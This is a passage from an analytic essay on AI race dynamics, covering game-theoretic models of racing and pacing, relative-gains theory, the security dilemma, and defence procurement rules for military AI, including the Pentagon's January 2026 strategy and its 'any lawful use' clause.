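In the example, the lower cutoff is 0.1, the hazard at which joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same. A firm that races alone gets at least as much as it would from a joint race, so nothing can keep it pacing when joint racing is worth more than joint pacing. The upper cutoff depends on α, and is 0.2 when α is 0.4 and β is 0.2. The cutoffs differ because a firm that slows down alone gives up more than one that slows down with its rival. It loses the growth from its own capability without the benefit of a slower rival.

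The right intervention depends on the region. Between the cutoffs, each firm will pace if it expects the other to, so public commitments and monitoring can be enough. Below the lower cutoff, commitments and monitoring don't work until something changes the payoffs or the speed of safety work. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, for example, both cutoffs halve, to 0.05 and 0.1, and pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.08. A designer can also shrink the part of profit that comes from overtaking a rival. If α falls to 0.3 and β to 0.1, joint progress is as valuable as before, but racing stops being an equilibrium once the hazard reaches 0.15 instead of 0.2.

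### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than those they have released. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model becomes visible, earns profit and creates risk only after a lag, L. A firm that has promised to pace can then race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if its rival responds by racing. In the example, with α at 0.4 and β at 0.2, cheating is worth 1/λ − [1/λ − 1/(λ + 0.1)]e^(−λL) under their formula. Pacing can last only if this value is at most 5, which gives the maximum lags below.

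| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria without a lag | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing | None |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 5 | Racing and pacing | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 5 | Racing and pacing | 3.1 |
| 0.18 | 3.6 | 5 | Racing and pacing | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing | Any |

If the rates are annual, the lags are in years. Disclosure is most urgent just above the lower hazard cutoff, where a delay of little more than a year would destroy an agreement that both firms want. If the hazard is low, no amount of disclosure will help. If it is very high, pacing is possible at any lag, although joint racing also remains an equilibrium when development is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding external evaluators in the companies could shorten the lag.

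Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that faster detection can also do harm. In their model, the risk comes only from further development, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of this after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster. The longest safe average delay is (λ − α + β)/(rα). In their example it is 15 units of time, which is very long because the hazard is so high (λ = 1) that racing has little value.

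Faster news can do harm when each firm suspects that its rival may be reckless and never stop. Two sensible firms can cooperate by both stopping on an agreed date, or one can stop first and count on the other to follow. Quick news makes stopping first safer, but it also makes it less risky to ignore the agreed date and wait for proof that the rival has stopped. In the example, with about an 8% chance that a rival is sensible, stopping together is an equilibrium if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first is worthwhile. These numbers come from one extreme set of parameters, but they are a reason to doubt that small improvements in monitoring help where trust is very low. A designer who cannot make detection fast may do better to work on building trust.

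### Laggards and partial safety fixes

The firms in these two models can always slow down, but they cannot choose between a safer and a more dangerous version of what they build. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives two states that choice. Each state's technical knowledge grows by chance. In every period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. The first state to succeed wins, and a disaster hurts both. Enmity is the harm a state sees in its rival's victory, as a share of the harm it sees in a disaster.

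Safety improvements can raise the total risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which neither the leader nor the laggard deploys anything yet if the most powerful version has at least about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting it from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further cuts below 16% would reduce the total risk.

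This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which faster safety progress favours restraint but a lower hazard above the threshold favours racing. At a safety speed of 0.5, a patch that cuts the hazard from 0.12 to 0.08 makes lasting joint pacing impossible. The effect of safety work therefore depends on whether it makes a system ready sooner or only makes an unready system less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until these reduce the risk substantially, or work on a less powerful version that states could use instead. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had held back from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. The advice is hard to follow because nobody can observe where the threshold lies, and withholding a fix leaves soldiers and civilians exposed if the state deploys anyway.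 When enmity is high, states often do deploy anyway, and safety improvements are then more likely to help.

Another result is that a state waits if it is far behind or does not much mind losing. The most dangerous state is one that is somewhat behind, fears losing and has a weapon that might work, because cutting corners is its best chance. The risk falls if that state catches up. Slowing a rival down can therefore reduce the danger or increase it, depending on whether the rival gives up or cuts corners. Lower enmity, by contrast, never raises the risk in the safest equilibrium.

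Stafford and Trager (2022) explain in *The IAEA Solution* why paying a laggard to stay out of the race often fails. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it no longer needs to pay, and the laggard can foresee this. If the leader shares some of its technology instead, the laggard stays close enough to start racing again, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. Stafford and Trager's example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states give up nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. When the rewards of winning are high, this arrangement works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The deal does not need perfect monitoring, a considerable advantage in AI, but the leader has to accept a rival that remains capable.

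### What rivals know about each other's capabilities

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, two hostile teams were more dangerous when they knew each other's capabilities. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show that this depends on how decisive the race is. They keep the trade-off between safety and performance but add luck. A state's odds of winning are e^(md), where d is its lead in performance and m is decisiveness. If two equal states both put full effort into safety, and one then cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% at m = 1, and to 65% at m = 6. Higher decisiveness usually brings more risk, because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by more.

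Openness about capabilities leads states to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they find they are close together. In the main simulation, where enmity is 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The risk is lowest when states do not know even their own capability, but this would be very hard for a designer to arrange.

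Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with historical cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted of a large arsenal of intercontinental missiles without proving it existed. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built up its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration in a close race, and it made the United States hurry. The model fits both cases, but they are only illustrations, and hostile governments might have reacted in a similar way for other reasons.

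A designer may find decisiveness easier to change than enmity. A prototype competition that leads straight to the production contract is highly decisive. Splitting the production work, or reopening the competition later, would make a small lead less valuable and openness about capabilities safer. In a race that remains decisive, the parties should disclose whether they are keeping the agreement, but be more careful about revealing exactly how close they are. These two kinds of disclosure are hard to separate in practice, because an inspector who checks for hidden development will also learn a good deal about capabilities.

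### Where the fit with military AI is poor

Fudenberg and Koh write about firms that maximise profit, although they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A defence ministry earns no profit, and it may value a better weapon only for its edge over a rival. In that case α and β are nearly equal, and joint progress is worth almost nothing. The lower cutoff then falls towards zero while the upper one stays at (1 − g)α. With both rates at 0.4 and a safety speed of 0.5, racing and pacing are both equilibria at almost any hazard up to 0.2. Even a small shared danger therefore makes joint pacing worthwhile, which is more favourable than the case of firms. But the states need trust across the whole range, and quick detection at its lower end. At a hazard of 0.05, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.9 years.

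The assumption of a shared disaster also fits much military AI poorly. Targeting software, for example, can fail without harming the rival. Some of the results still hold in such cases. Stafford and colleagues find the same two patterns when a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which the loss falls only on the developer that takes the risk, and the game has the same three regions. Unsafe development is the only equilibrium up to a risk of about 52%, safe and unsafe development are both equilibria from there to about 92%, and safe development is the only equilibrium above that. The results do not hold if the harm falls on people whom neither side counts, because both governments then treat the risk as zero and race. An agreement on such systems first has to make states lose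 something when they cause this harm.

The third problem is the number of players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's illustrative numbers, two racing companies each put 11% of their computing power into making models more capable, three put in 50%, and four or five put in the maximum of 95%. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that a new company adds no hazard if every company keeps the same share of computing power on capability. If each company brings its own hazard, individual companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of these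 results is more useful than the exact percentages.

With three companies, a common limit on research shares would cut the probability of catastrophe to 6%. If only one company adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly and most of the benefit is lost. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed. In the model, making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The reduction would be larger if the companies did not respond by racing faster. To slow development, a designer has to limit speed directly and bind every serious competitor to the limit.

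## Checking what the parties value and what they owe

The payoffs so far have mostly measured what each side gets for itself. Governments also consider relative gains, the term political scientists use for gains measured against a rival's. A deal that leaves both sides better off can fail because one fears what the other will do with its share.

### When a good deal stops being acceptable

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued that theorists who were hopeful about cooperation between states had misunderstood this problem. No higher authority protects states from each other, so a partner may later become an enemy and use its gains to arm. Grieco cites the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" In Grieco's account, all states fear that others will come out ahead, even if they don't all want to come out ahead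 themselves.

A simple way to express this fear is to subtract part of the rival's gain from a state's own:

payoff = own gain − w × rival's gain

Here w is the rivalry weight, which runs from 0, where a state doesn't care what its rival gets, to 1, where it minds its rival's gains as much as it values its own. Suppose two states could pool battlefield data to train a model, and the project is worth 2 to one and 4 to the other. The state with the smaller share values the project at 2 − 4w, so it refuses if w is above 0.5, even though the project would leave it better off.

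If both states have a weight of 0.6, the one with the larger share still wants the deal and can secure it by handing over slightly more than 0.25. Grieco mentions several payments of this kind. For instance, special subsidies helped attract Italy and Ireland to the European Monetary System, and Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank, partly to win over Norway.

An even deal is acceptable at any weight below 1, but it becomes harder to sustain as the weight rises. The table applies the formula to the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last column gives the shared disaster loss, c, above which racing alone is worse than mutual restraint.

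| Rivalry weight | Mutual restraint | Mutual race | Discount factor needed | Disaster loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No loss is enough |

The government with a discount factor of 0.76 in the earlier example would keep its promise only if its weight were below about 0.46. The disaster loss needed rises so steeply because the formula counts the rival's losses as partly offsetting the government's own. A government may instead count its own losses in full, without this offset, and then the loss needed at a weight of 0.5 is 3.5 instead of 7. Fudenberg and Koh's more favourable result for a ministry that values only its edge over a rival also assumes that the ministry counts the disaster in full.

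Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use the same form for AI. They define a state's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient", w, times its opponent's. They conclude that a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and that both states therefore cut their work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) to a minimum. But the formula counts only capability, so pausing alone lowers a state's score whatever the value of w, even zero. If both states give up one unit of capability, each loses 1 − w, so mutual restraint raises their scores only if w is above 1. Catalini, Hui and Wu bring in the value of safety separately, when they compare this outcome with what would be best for the world. A designer who borrows the formula should add a term for the disaster loss.

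### How much relative gains matter

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but found that they matter much less when more states are involved. Suppose a state compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. With one rival, it rejects the data project at any weight above 0.5. With four rivals, only one of which takes part, the average rival gains 1, and the state accepts the project at any weight below 2. Although it still falls behind its partner, it moves ahead of the three rivals that stay out. For the same reason, fear of a common rival can lead allies to cooperate.

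Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the contest was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In the worked example, how much they matter depends on how far the contest is from the dividing line. The stag hunt at c = 2.5 turns back into a prisoner's dilemma at a weight of only 0.09, while the one at c = 6 remains a stag hunt up to a weight of 0.44.

In a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. Snidal replied with a further proof that did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Which argument applies to military AI depends on whom a government fears. A medium-sized power with several possible partners is close to Snidal's case, but the United States and China each worry mainly about the other, so adding more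 states to an agreement may do little to reduce their rivalry.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questioned whether states have a fixed taste for relative gains. In his model, their concern about relative gains depends on the constraints they face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's guide to the debate, notes that this makes the strength of the concern something to explain rather than assume. If a government sees a 10% chance of war, for example, and each unit of its rival's capability would do it 4 units of damage in that war, its rivalry weight is 0.4. Halving either the chance of war or the damage halves the weight. A designer can therefore start with cooperation on something that is hard to turn into a weapon, such as maintenance forecasting, before trying to agree on targeting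 software.

### The security dilemma and software

Fear of a rival's gains can also grow when neither side wants a war, which is the security dilemma Scharre sees in military AI. Jervis (1978) gives the example of Britain in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy large enough to do that could also threaten other countries' coasts and colonies.

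Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 that favoured building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the cases where only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, but not the case where neither did. A defence ministry that compares its AI programmes only with a rival's expected programme also leaves out mutual restraint.

According to Jervis, the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The first variable includes whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, and whether it is better to strike first or to wait.

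| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | Most dangerous: states that want peace arm like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but states may find compatible policies |
| Easy to tell apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; there is some warning | Safest |

Software does badly on Jervis's second variable, whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones. His clearest examples of defensive weapons are fortifications, which cannot move into enemy territory. The same command network can direct a defence or an invasion, and an update can change what a drone does without changing how it looks. Jervis admits that the line was never sharp even for hardware. Egypt's air defences, for instance, made its 1973 attack on Israel possible. But some cases are clear, and with military AI, the surrounding equipment is often a better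 guide to a system's purpose than the code.

The scores on the first variable vary by use. These are rough judgements:

| Use of AI | Can a rival tell what it is for? | Which side has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand for spare parts | No | Neither, clearly |
| Running short-range air defences at a fixed site | Mostly, from the radars and launchers | Defence |
| Finding flaws in software | No | Whoever acts first, by repairing the flaw or exploiting it |
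| Choosing targets at high speed | No | Offence, if the first strike decides the battle |

An attacker who finds a software flaw may also want to strike early, before the other side repairs it. Catalini and colleagues argue that openly available models can help defenders, because many more people can look for weaknesses and share repairs, but they say the net effect is an empirical question. Nuclear weapons complicate the table further. Jervis regards a system that protects a country's cities as offensive when peace depends on each side's ability to retaliate, because it would let that country attack without fearing the reply. AI that tracks submarines carrying nuclear missiles would be destabilising for the same reason.

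Later work suggests that a stronger defence does not always help. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a defensive advantage makes it hard for a peaceful state to prove its motives, because every state then buys defensive weapons. States can safely reveal their motives only if offensive and defensive weapons are distinct and neither has the advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that states are best off when defence has a large advantage. As offence gets stronger, however, their welfare falls and then rises, so an intermediate balance can be worse than a strongly offensive one. Since a rival can rarely tell what software is for, a government that wants to reassure it probably has to show how it tests and controls its systems, as well as what it buys.

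A state can also wait for such evidence if being cheated would not ruin it. Jervis considers the fear of exploitation the strongest driver of the dilemma. He thinks the best situation is one in which a state loses little if its partner cheats but a lot if cooperation breaks down for good. Short leads in AI help limit the loss from cheating. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But these are general models, and a few months' lead could still matter a great deal in a war.

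### Moving first without assurance

Thomas Hobbes described the underlying problem in *Leviathan* (1651). Two people in a state of nature, with no government over them, make an agreement in which one has to act first. "He that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after", Hobbes wrote, because promises are too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people fear a power that can enforce those promises. In his view, people therefore have a duty to seek peace, but no duty to make themselves easy prey. His solution is a sovereign who punishes those who break agreements.

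States have no such sovereign, and Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. But he thought their position was less miserable than that of individuals without a government. One reason, according to Jervis, is that states are much harder to destroy than people. The philosopher Charles Beitz criticizes the comparison in *Political Theory and International Relations*, arguing that the image of a global state of nature treats nations as largely self-sufficient. That is a poor description of countries that buy chips and software from each other and hire each other's engineers.

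Hobbes also holds that a party may withdraw from an agreement out of fear only if something new has happened since it signed, such as a sign that the other side will not do its part. A danger it already knew about does not count. An agreement on military AI could likewise list the evidence that would release a party, so that general suspicion is not enough.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to show that rational parties can keep agreements without a sovereign to enforce them. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what benefits it most at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates only with parties it expects to cooperate, as long as this leaves it better off than if nobody did, and keeps its word to them even when it would gain more by cheating. Gauthier argues that constraint is the more rational disposition because others can partly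 see which disposition a party has and will exclude a likely cheat from beneficial agreements.

The argument depends on how well the parties can tell constrained maximisers from cheats. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a cheat exploits one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and half of all parties constrained, a party does better by being constrained only if p is more than 2.5 times q. If only one party in five is constrained, p must be more than four times q. If half are constrained but everyone has a rivalry weight of 0.5, p must be more than 7.5 times q.

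Critics have raised several objections:

- It may pay to be the kind of party that keeps promises, but once the other side has performed, cheating still pays more. Derek Parfit and others argued that a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts. Gauthier replied that if the disposition is rational, so are the acts that follow from it. In a 1984 article, he accepted that this could make it rational to carry out a nuclear threat after deterrence had failed, which many readers took as a reason to reject the argument.
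- Governments can hide their intentions, and they change. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that correctly reads one president's character learns little about the next.
- The agreement includes only parties that have something to offer. A village near a battlefield can neither help nor threaten the states that are developing targeting software, so a morality based on mutual advantage gives them little reason to protect it.

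The first two objections are reasons to build inspections and penalties into an agreement instead of relying on the parties' character. The third is harder to answer, because two governments could keep every promise to each other under an agreement that endangers everyone else.

### What a government owes its citizens and others

A government that takes a risk for the sake of peace takes it with other people's lives, so it has a strong reason not to disarm alone when it faces a hostile rival. It has the same reason not to race, since its citizens did not agree to bear the risk of an accidental war either.

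Most moral views allow a government to favour its own citizens when it distributes benefits, but give it much less freedom to put foreigners in danger. Racing can therefore be wrong even when it is each government's best choice. In the running example, a state gains 2 by racing if its rival holds back, and 1 if its rival races too. Suppose that its racing also adds an expected loss of 4 for people in other countries. On a simple count, the state can then justify racing only if it values their losses at less than half as much as its own citizens' gains when the rival holds back, and less than a quarter as much when the rival races. Views based on rights are often stricter, because the people at risk have not consented and get nothing in return.

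This calculation includes only the danger that a state adds, so racing adds nothing if the rival would cause the same disaster anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to this defence of racing by arguing that a rival is substantially less likely to race if the first state holds back. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in Chinese rhetoric or investment for the view that China was pursuing a race to AGI. That evidence is more than a year old and does not cover military AI in general, so a government should check the claim again for the system it wants to build.

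Companies similarly overlook some of the harm they may cause. In Gan's model, each of N competing companies takes into account only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds. When they coordinate, they count the harm to each other, but they still maximise only their own total payoff, which leaves out the public. A cooperative agreement among developers can therefore be good for all of its members and still too dangerous for everyone else.

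### The moral case for rivalry

Restraint can also lead to deaths. If a rival attacks because a state is weak, that state's citizens suffer, and so do people in neighbouring countries. This is a serious argument for keeping up with a rival, but deterrence does not always require a lead. Jervis observed that the United States spent less than 1% of its national income on deterring a direct attack, and that a state could offset a rival's expensive search for a first-strike capability by spending much less on protecting its own ability to retaliate. Deterrence is also a poor excuse for cutting tests, because a system that fails in battle does not deter a rival that knows about the failure.

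Another argument is that some states would use a lead better than others. Abiri quotes Vice President Vance's 2025 warning that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their military and surveillance capabilities, and OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri rejects the conclusion that governments should therefore drop safeguards, and argues that companies and politicians benefit from that conclusion. But the underlying concern is reasonable, because a government that faces elections, courts and a free press has more to lose by abusing its power.

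How much racing this justifies depends on how much racing raises the accountable state's chance of leading and how much accident risk it adds. Suppose other countries would suffer an expected loss of 2 if the more accountable state leads and 6 if its rival does. If racing raises the accountable state's chance of leading from 50% to 60%, it reduces their expected loss by 0.4. If it also adds more than 0.4 in expected losses from accidents, they are worse off. The argument for racing is weaker still if the state wins by removing the oversight that made it accountable. Each government will also tend to overrate its own accountability.

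Cooperation can strengthen an oppressive government. After the Napoleonic Wars, the Austrian statesman Metternich argued that great powers had a duty to supervise smaller governments and keep them from dangerous changes. Austria wanted the powers to regulate most disputes together, partly because it feared that revolutions abroad would encourage unrest at home. British leaders rejected the doctrine. This kind of cooperation may well have reduced the risk of war between the powers, but it harmed people who wanted a different government.

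Joint development carries the greatest danger because it can give a repressive government new tools. Mutual limits on what each side deploys are safer in this respect, although they may free money for repression. Shared safeguards have to be judged one by one. A method that prevents false alarms in a missile-warning system is of little use against dissidents, but one that makes a system better at recognising faces can help the police find them.

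## Setting procurement rules so that developers do not compete on weaker safeguards

A defence ministry can change how it buys AI without a rival state's consent. Its rules for awarding contracts determine what a developer gains by testing less or by giving up use restrictions (contract terms or technical safeguards that limit what a customer may do with a model). If the rules favour bidders with fewer safeguards, companies may drop theirs even if they would all prefer to keep them.

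### A contract worth 200

Suppose two equally good developers bid for a contract worth 200 to the winner. Dropping its safeguards costs a bidder 30 whether or not it wins, for example because engineers resign or other customers leave. If the bids are alike, each bidder can expect 100 from the contract, either as a 50% chance of winning all of it or as half of the work.

| Award rule | Both keep safeguards | Only one drops them | Both drop them | Result |
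|---|---|---|---|---|
| One winner, and the buyer prefers fewer restrictions | 100 each | 170 for the one that drops, 0 for the other | 70 each | Both drop |
| Equal split, whatever the safeguards | 100 each | 70 for the one that drops, 100 for the other | 70 each | Both keep |
| A common rule disqualifies anyone who drops | 100 each | −30 for the one that drops, 200 for the other | −30 each | Both keep |
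| Equal split, but the buyer bars restricted bidders | 0 each | 170 for the one that drops, 0 for the other | 70 each | Both drop |

When one firm wins all the work and the buyer prefers fewer restrictions, the bidders are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each is tempted to weaken its safeguards, and both end up with a payoff of 70 instead of 100. Splitting the work equally or holding all bidders to a common rule removes that temptation. But splitting the work doesn't help if the buyer bars bidders that impose restrictions, because a firm that keeps its safeguards then gets nothing.

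Even a partial preference for less restricted firms can lead bidders to drop their safeguards. A bidder gains by dropping them if keeping them would reduce its expected share of the contract by more than 15 percentage points, which is 30 divided by the contract's value of 200. Both firms therefore drop their safeguards if the less restricted firm would get 70% of the work, but keep them if it would get 60%. For a contract worth 1,000, a loss of just over 3 points is enough, so the largest awards need the most careful rules.

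An equal split also works only for safeguards that developers want to keep, such as some use restrictions. Skipping tests may save a developer money. If it saves 10, a firm with half of the work gets 110 without the tests and 100 with them, so both firms skip them. Thorough testing therefore usually needs a common rule or a reward.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, sent senior Pentagon leaders a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which treats military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth argues that commercial AI is improving so fast that the military cannot rely on models that are months old, and that the United States must build on its existing lead. He says the country has advantages in computing power, private investment and two decades of combat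 data, but that the data is useless if developers cannot access it. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

His main orders are:

- Seven "pace-setting projects" must each have one accountable leader, report progress monthly and give a first demonstration within six months. They range from AI agents for battle management to a platform that gives three million staff access to leading models.
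- The Chief Digital and AI Office must track and rank other AI projects by speed and impact. Data on usage and mission impact will largely decide which projects get money.
- Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion".
- The same office must set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, as another primary criterion. Hegseth wants no models with "ideological 'tuning'".
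- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The "blockers" he lists include testing and certification, security authorisations, contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- Programme managers must insist on modular designs, with enough documentation for another company to connect its own components without the main contractor's help.
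- Within 180 days, which meant by 8 July 2026, every contract for AI services had to include standard "any lawful use" language. Such a clause lets the military use a model for every purpose the law permits, without further limits from the developer.

Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office runs the board, gave the same reason for the hurry. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes him as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era."

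Some of these orders should make competition healthier. Defense One (2026) reports that people generally see open designs as good for start-ups. But neither of the primary criteria rewards developers for thorough testing, and the memo also tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The last row of the table describes this situation. The Pentagon had spread its July 2025 agreements across four developers, but this did not protect Anthropic's restrictions once the department required models without them. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court.

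In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) criticises the wider approach, which she calls "regulation by contract". Agreements between the government and individual companies now supply many of the rules for military AI, although they bind only their signatories and were not designed for public debate or democratic accountability. Starting from "any lawful use" also shifts the burden to developers, who have to justify and negotiate each safeguard. The government then acts on its own reading of what is lawful, while a developer that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling. Tillipman reads the memo as covering technical safeguards too, such as a model's refusals. She adds that the administration is also cutting back the standard procurement rules, so more depends on what each company can negotiate. The General Services Administration has proposed a similar clause for civilian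 agencies.

Tillipman reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described this pressure to his employees in March 2026, soon after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. He said he expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government in effect, "We'll do whatever you want." This is a competitor's guess, not evidence of what xAI offered. But in the example, the belief alone is enough to create the pressure, because a bidder that expects its rival to drop all safeguards has a choice between 0 and 70.

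Altman also hoped that having the best models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", meaning its monitoring and technical limits. In the example, a good enough model could keep the loss from having safeguards below 15 points. This protection lasts only as long as the lead in quality does. Dropping safeguards also drew a backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, some users boycotted OpenAI, and the company announced changes to its agreement within days.

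The Pentagon has a reasonable case against letting suppliers decide how the military uses their products. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. He thinks companies should be free to refuse work, and the government free to buy elsewhere. But he notes that much surveillance law predates software that can monitor millions of people at once, so "lawful" now covers more than it used to. Procurement rules should treat use restrictions and testing differently, because use restrictions raise the question of who should decide how the military acts, whereas a buyer has little to gain from a system that nobody has tested properly.

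### Design choices and how they fail

Awarding contracts to several suppliers discourages competition on weaker safeguards only if each supplier can count on real work. A ceiling, such as the $200 million in the 2025 agreements, limits spending but does not guarantee it. Splitting the work at the prototype stage, as with NGC2, also leaves most of the competition in place if one firm then gets the larger role. To check whether a split is working, an auditor should compare the orders each supplier receives with its nominal share. If orders shift towards the least restricted supplier, developers will notice, regardless of the shares stated in the award notice. Splitting also adds work for the military, which has to integrate and maintain more than one product.

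In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, lead counsel at a defence technology company, warns that a company that invests in safeguards puts itself at a disadvantage if buyers look mainly at cost, delivery dates and technical performance. She recommends that buyers make compliance with the law of war a condition of entry, broken down into requirements they can check, and give extra points for qualities such as robustness, traceability and ease of auditing.

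The weight given to safeguards in scoring bids has to be large enough to offset what a bidder gains by weakening them. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, skipping tests earns a bidder 8 extra points for price and early delivery but loses it half of the points available for safeguards. If safeguards carry 10 points, that bidder still finishes 3 points ahead of an otherwise identical bidder that runs the tests. If they carry 20, it finishes 2 points behind, and the two tie when safeguards carry 16.

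A large weight for safeguards has little effect if evaluators give every bidder nearly the same safeguards score. If 20 points are available and the bidders' scores differ by only 2, safeguards shift the result by 2 points. An auditor can check past awards by recalculating them without the safeguards criterion. If the same companies would have won every time, the criterion has probably not influenced anyone's design.

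A minimum test standard stops bidders from competing below a certain level, but gives them no reason to exceed it. It also encourages developers to prepare for the test instead of the battlefield. Systems that all pass comfortably and then fail in use are a warning sign of this, so the buyer needs to record failures in the field and compare them with test results. If a supplier replaces its model within 30 days of each release, a certificate for the previous version also proves little about the new one. Allenhöfer suggests that the supply contract should oblige the manufacturer to accept a new review when a system changes beyond a set threshold, and to make any modifications the review requires.

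**Interoperability and data rights.** A supplier that controls the interfaces or the data can make itself very expensive to replace, which makes the first contract more valuable to win. If the winner of the contract worth 200 can also count on 400 in later work, a bidder will drop its safeguards when keeping them would reduce its chance of winning by just over 5 percentage points, instead of 15. Open interfaces and government rights to the data allow real competition for the later work.

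When a buyer can easily replace a developer, it can also more easily drop one because of its safeguards. As Rozenshtein puts it, if Anthropic holds firm, the government will get unconstrained AI from someone else. Open designs therefore need a common minimum standard for safeguards. A buyer can recognise lock-in when only one company bids to continue the work, or when an outside company cannot connect its product without the first supplier's engineers. A realistic way to check for lock-in is to pay another company to replace one component before the main contract comes up for renewal.

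A safeguard rule works only to the extent that bidders expect officials to apply it. Suppose the buyer disqualifies firms without safeguards but may waive the rule, and the less restricted bidder wins if it does. If its rival keeps safeguards, a bidder gains by dropping its own when the chance of a waiver is above 65%, the point at which dropping them yields the same payoff as keeping them (200 × 0.65 − 30 = 100). The easiest way to lower that chance is to give the waiver decision to someone with no stake in the delivery date. The Barrier Removal Board has the opposite arrangement, because it belongs to the office that receives the monthly speed reports.

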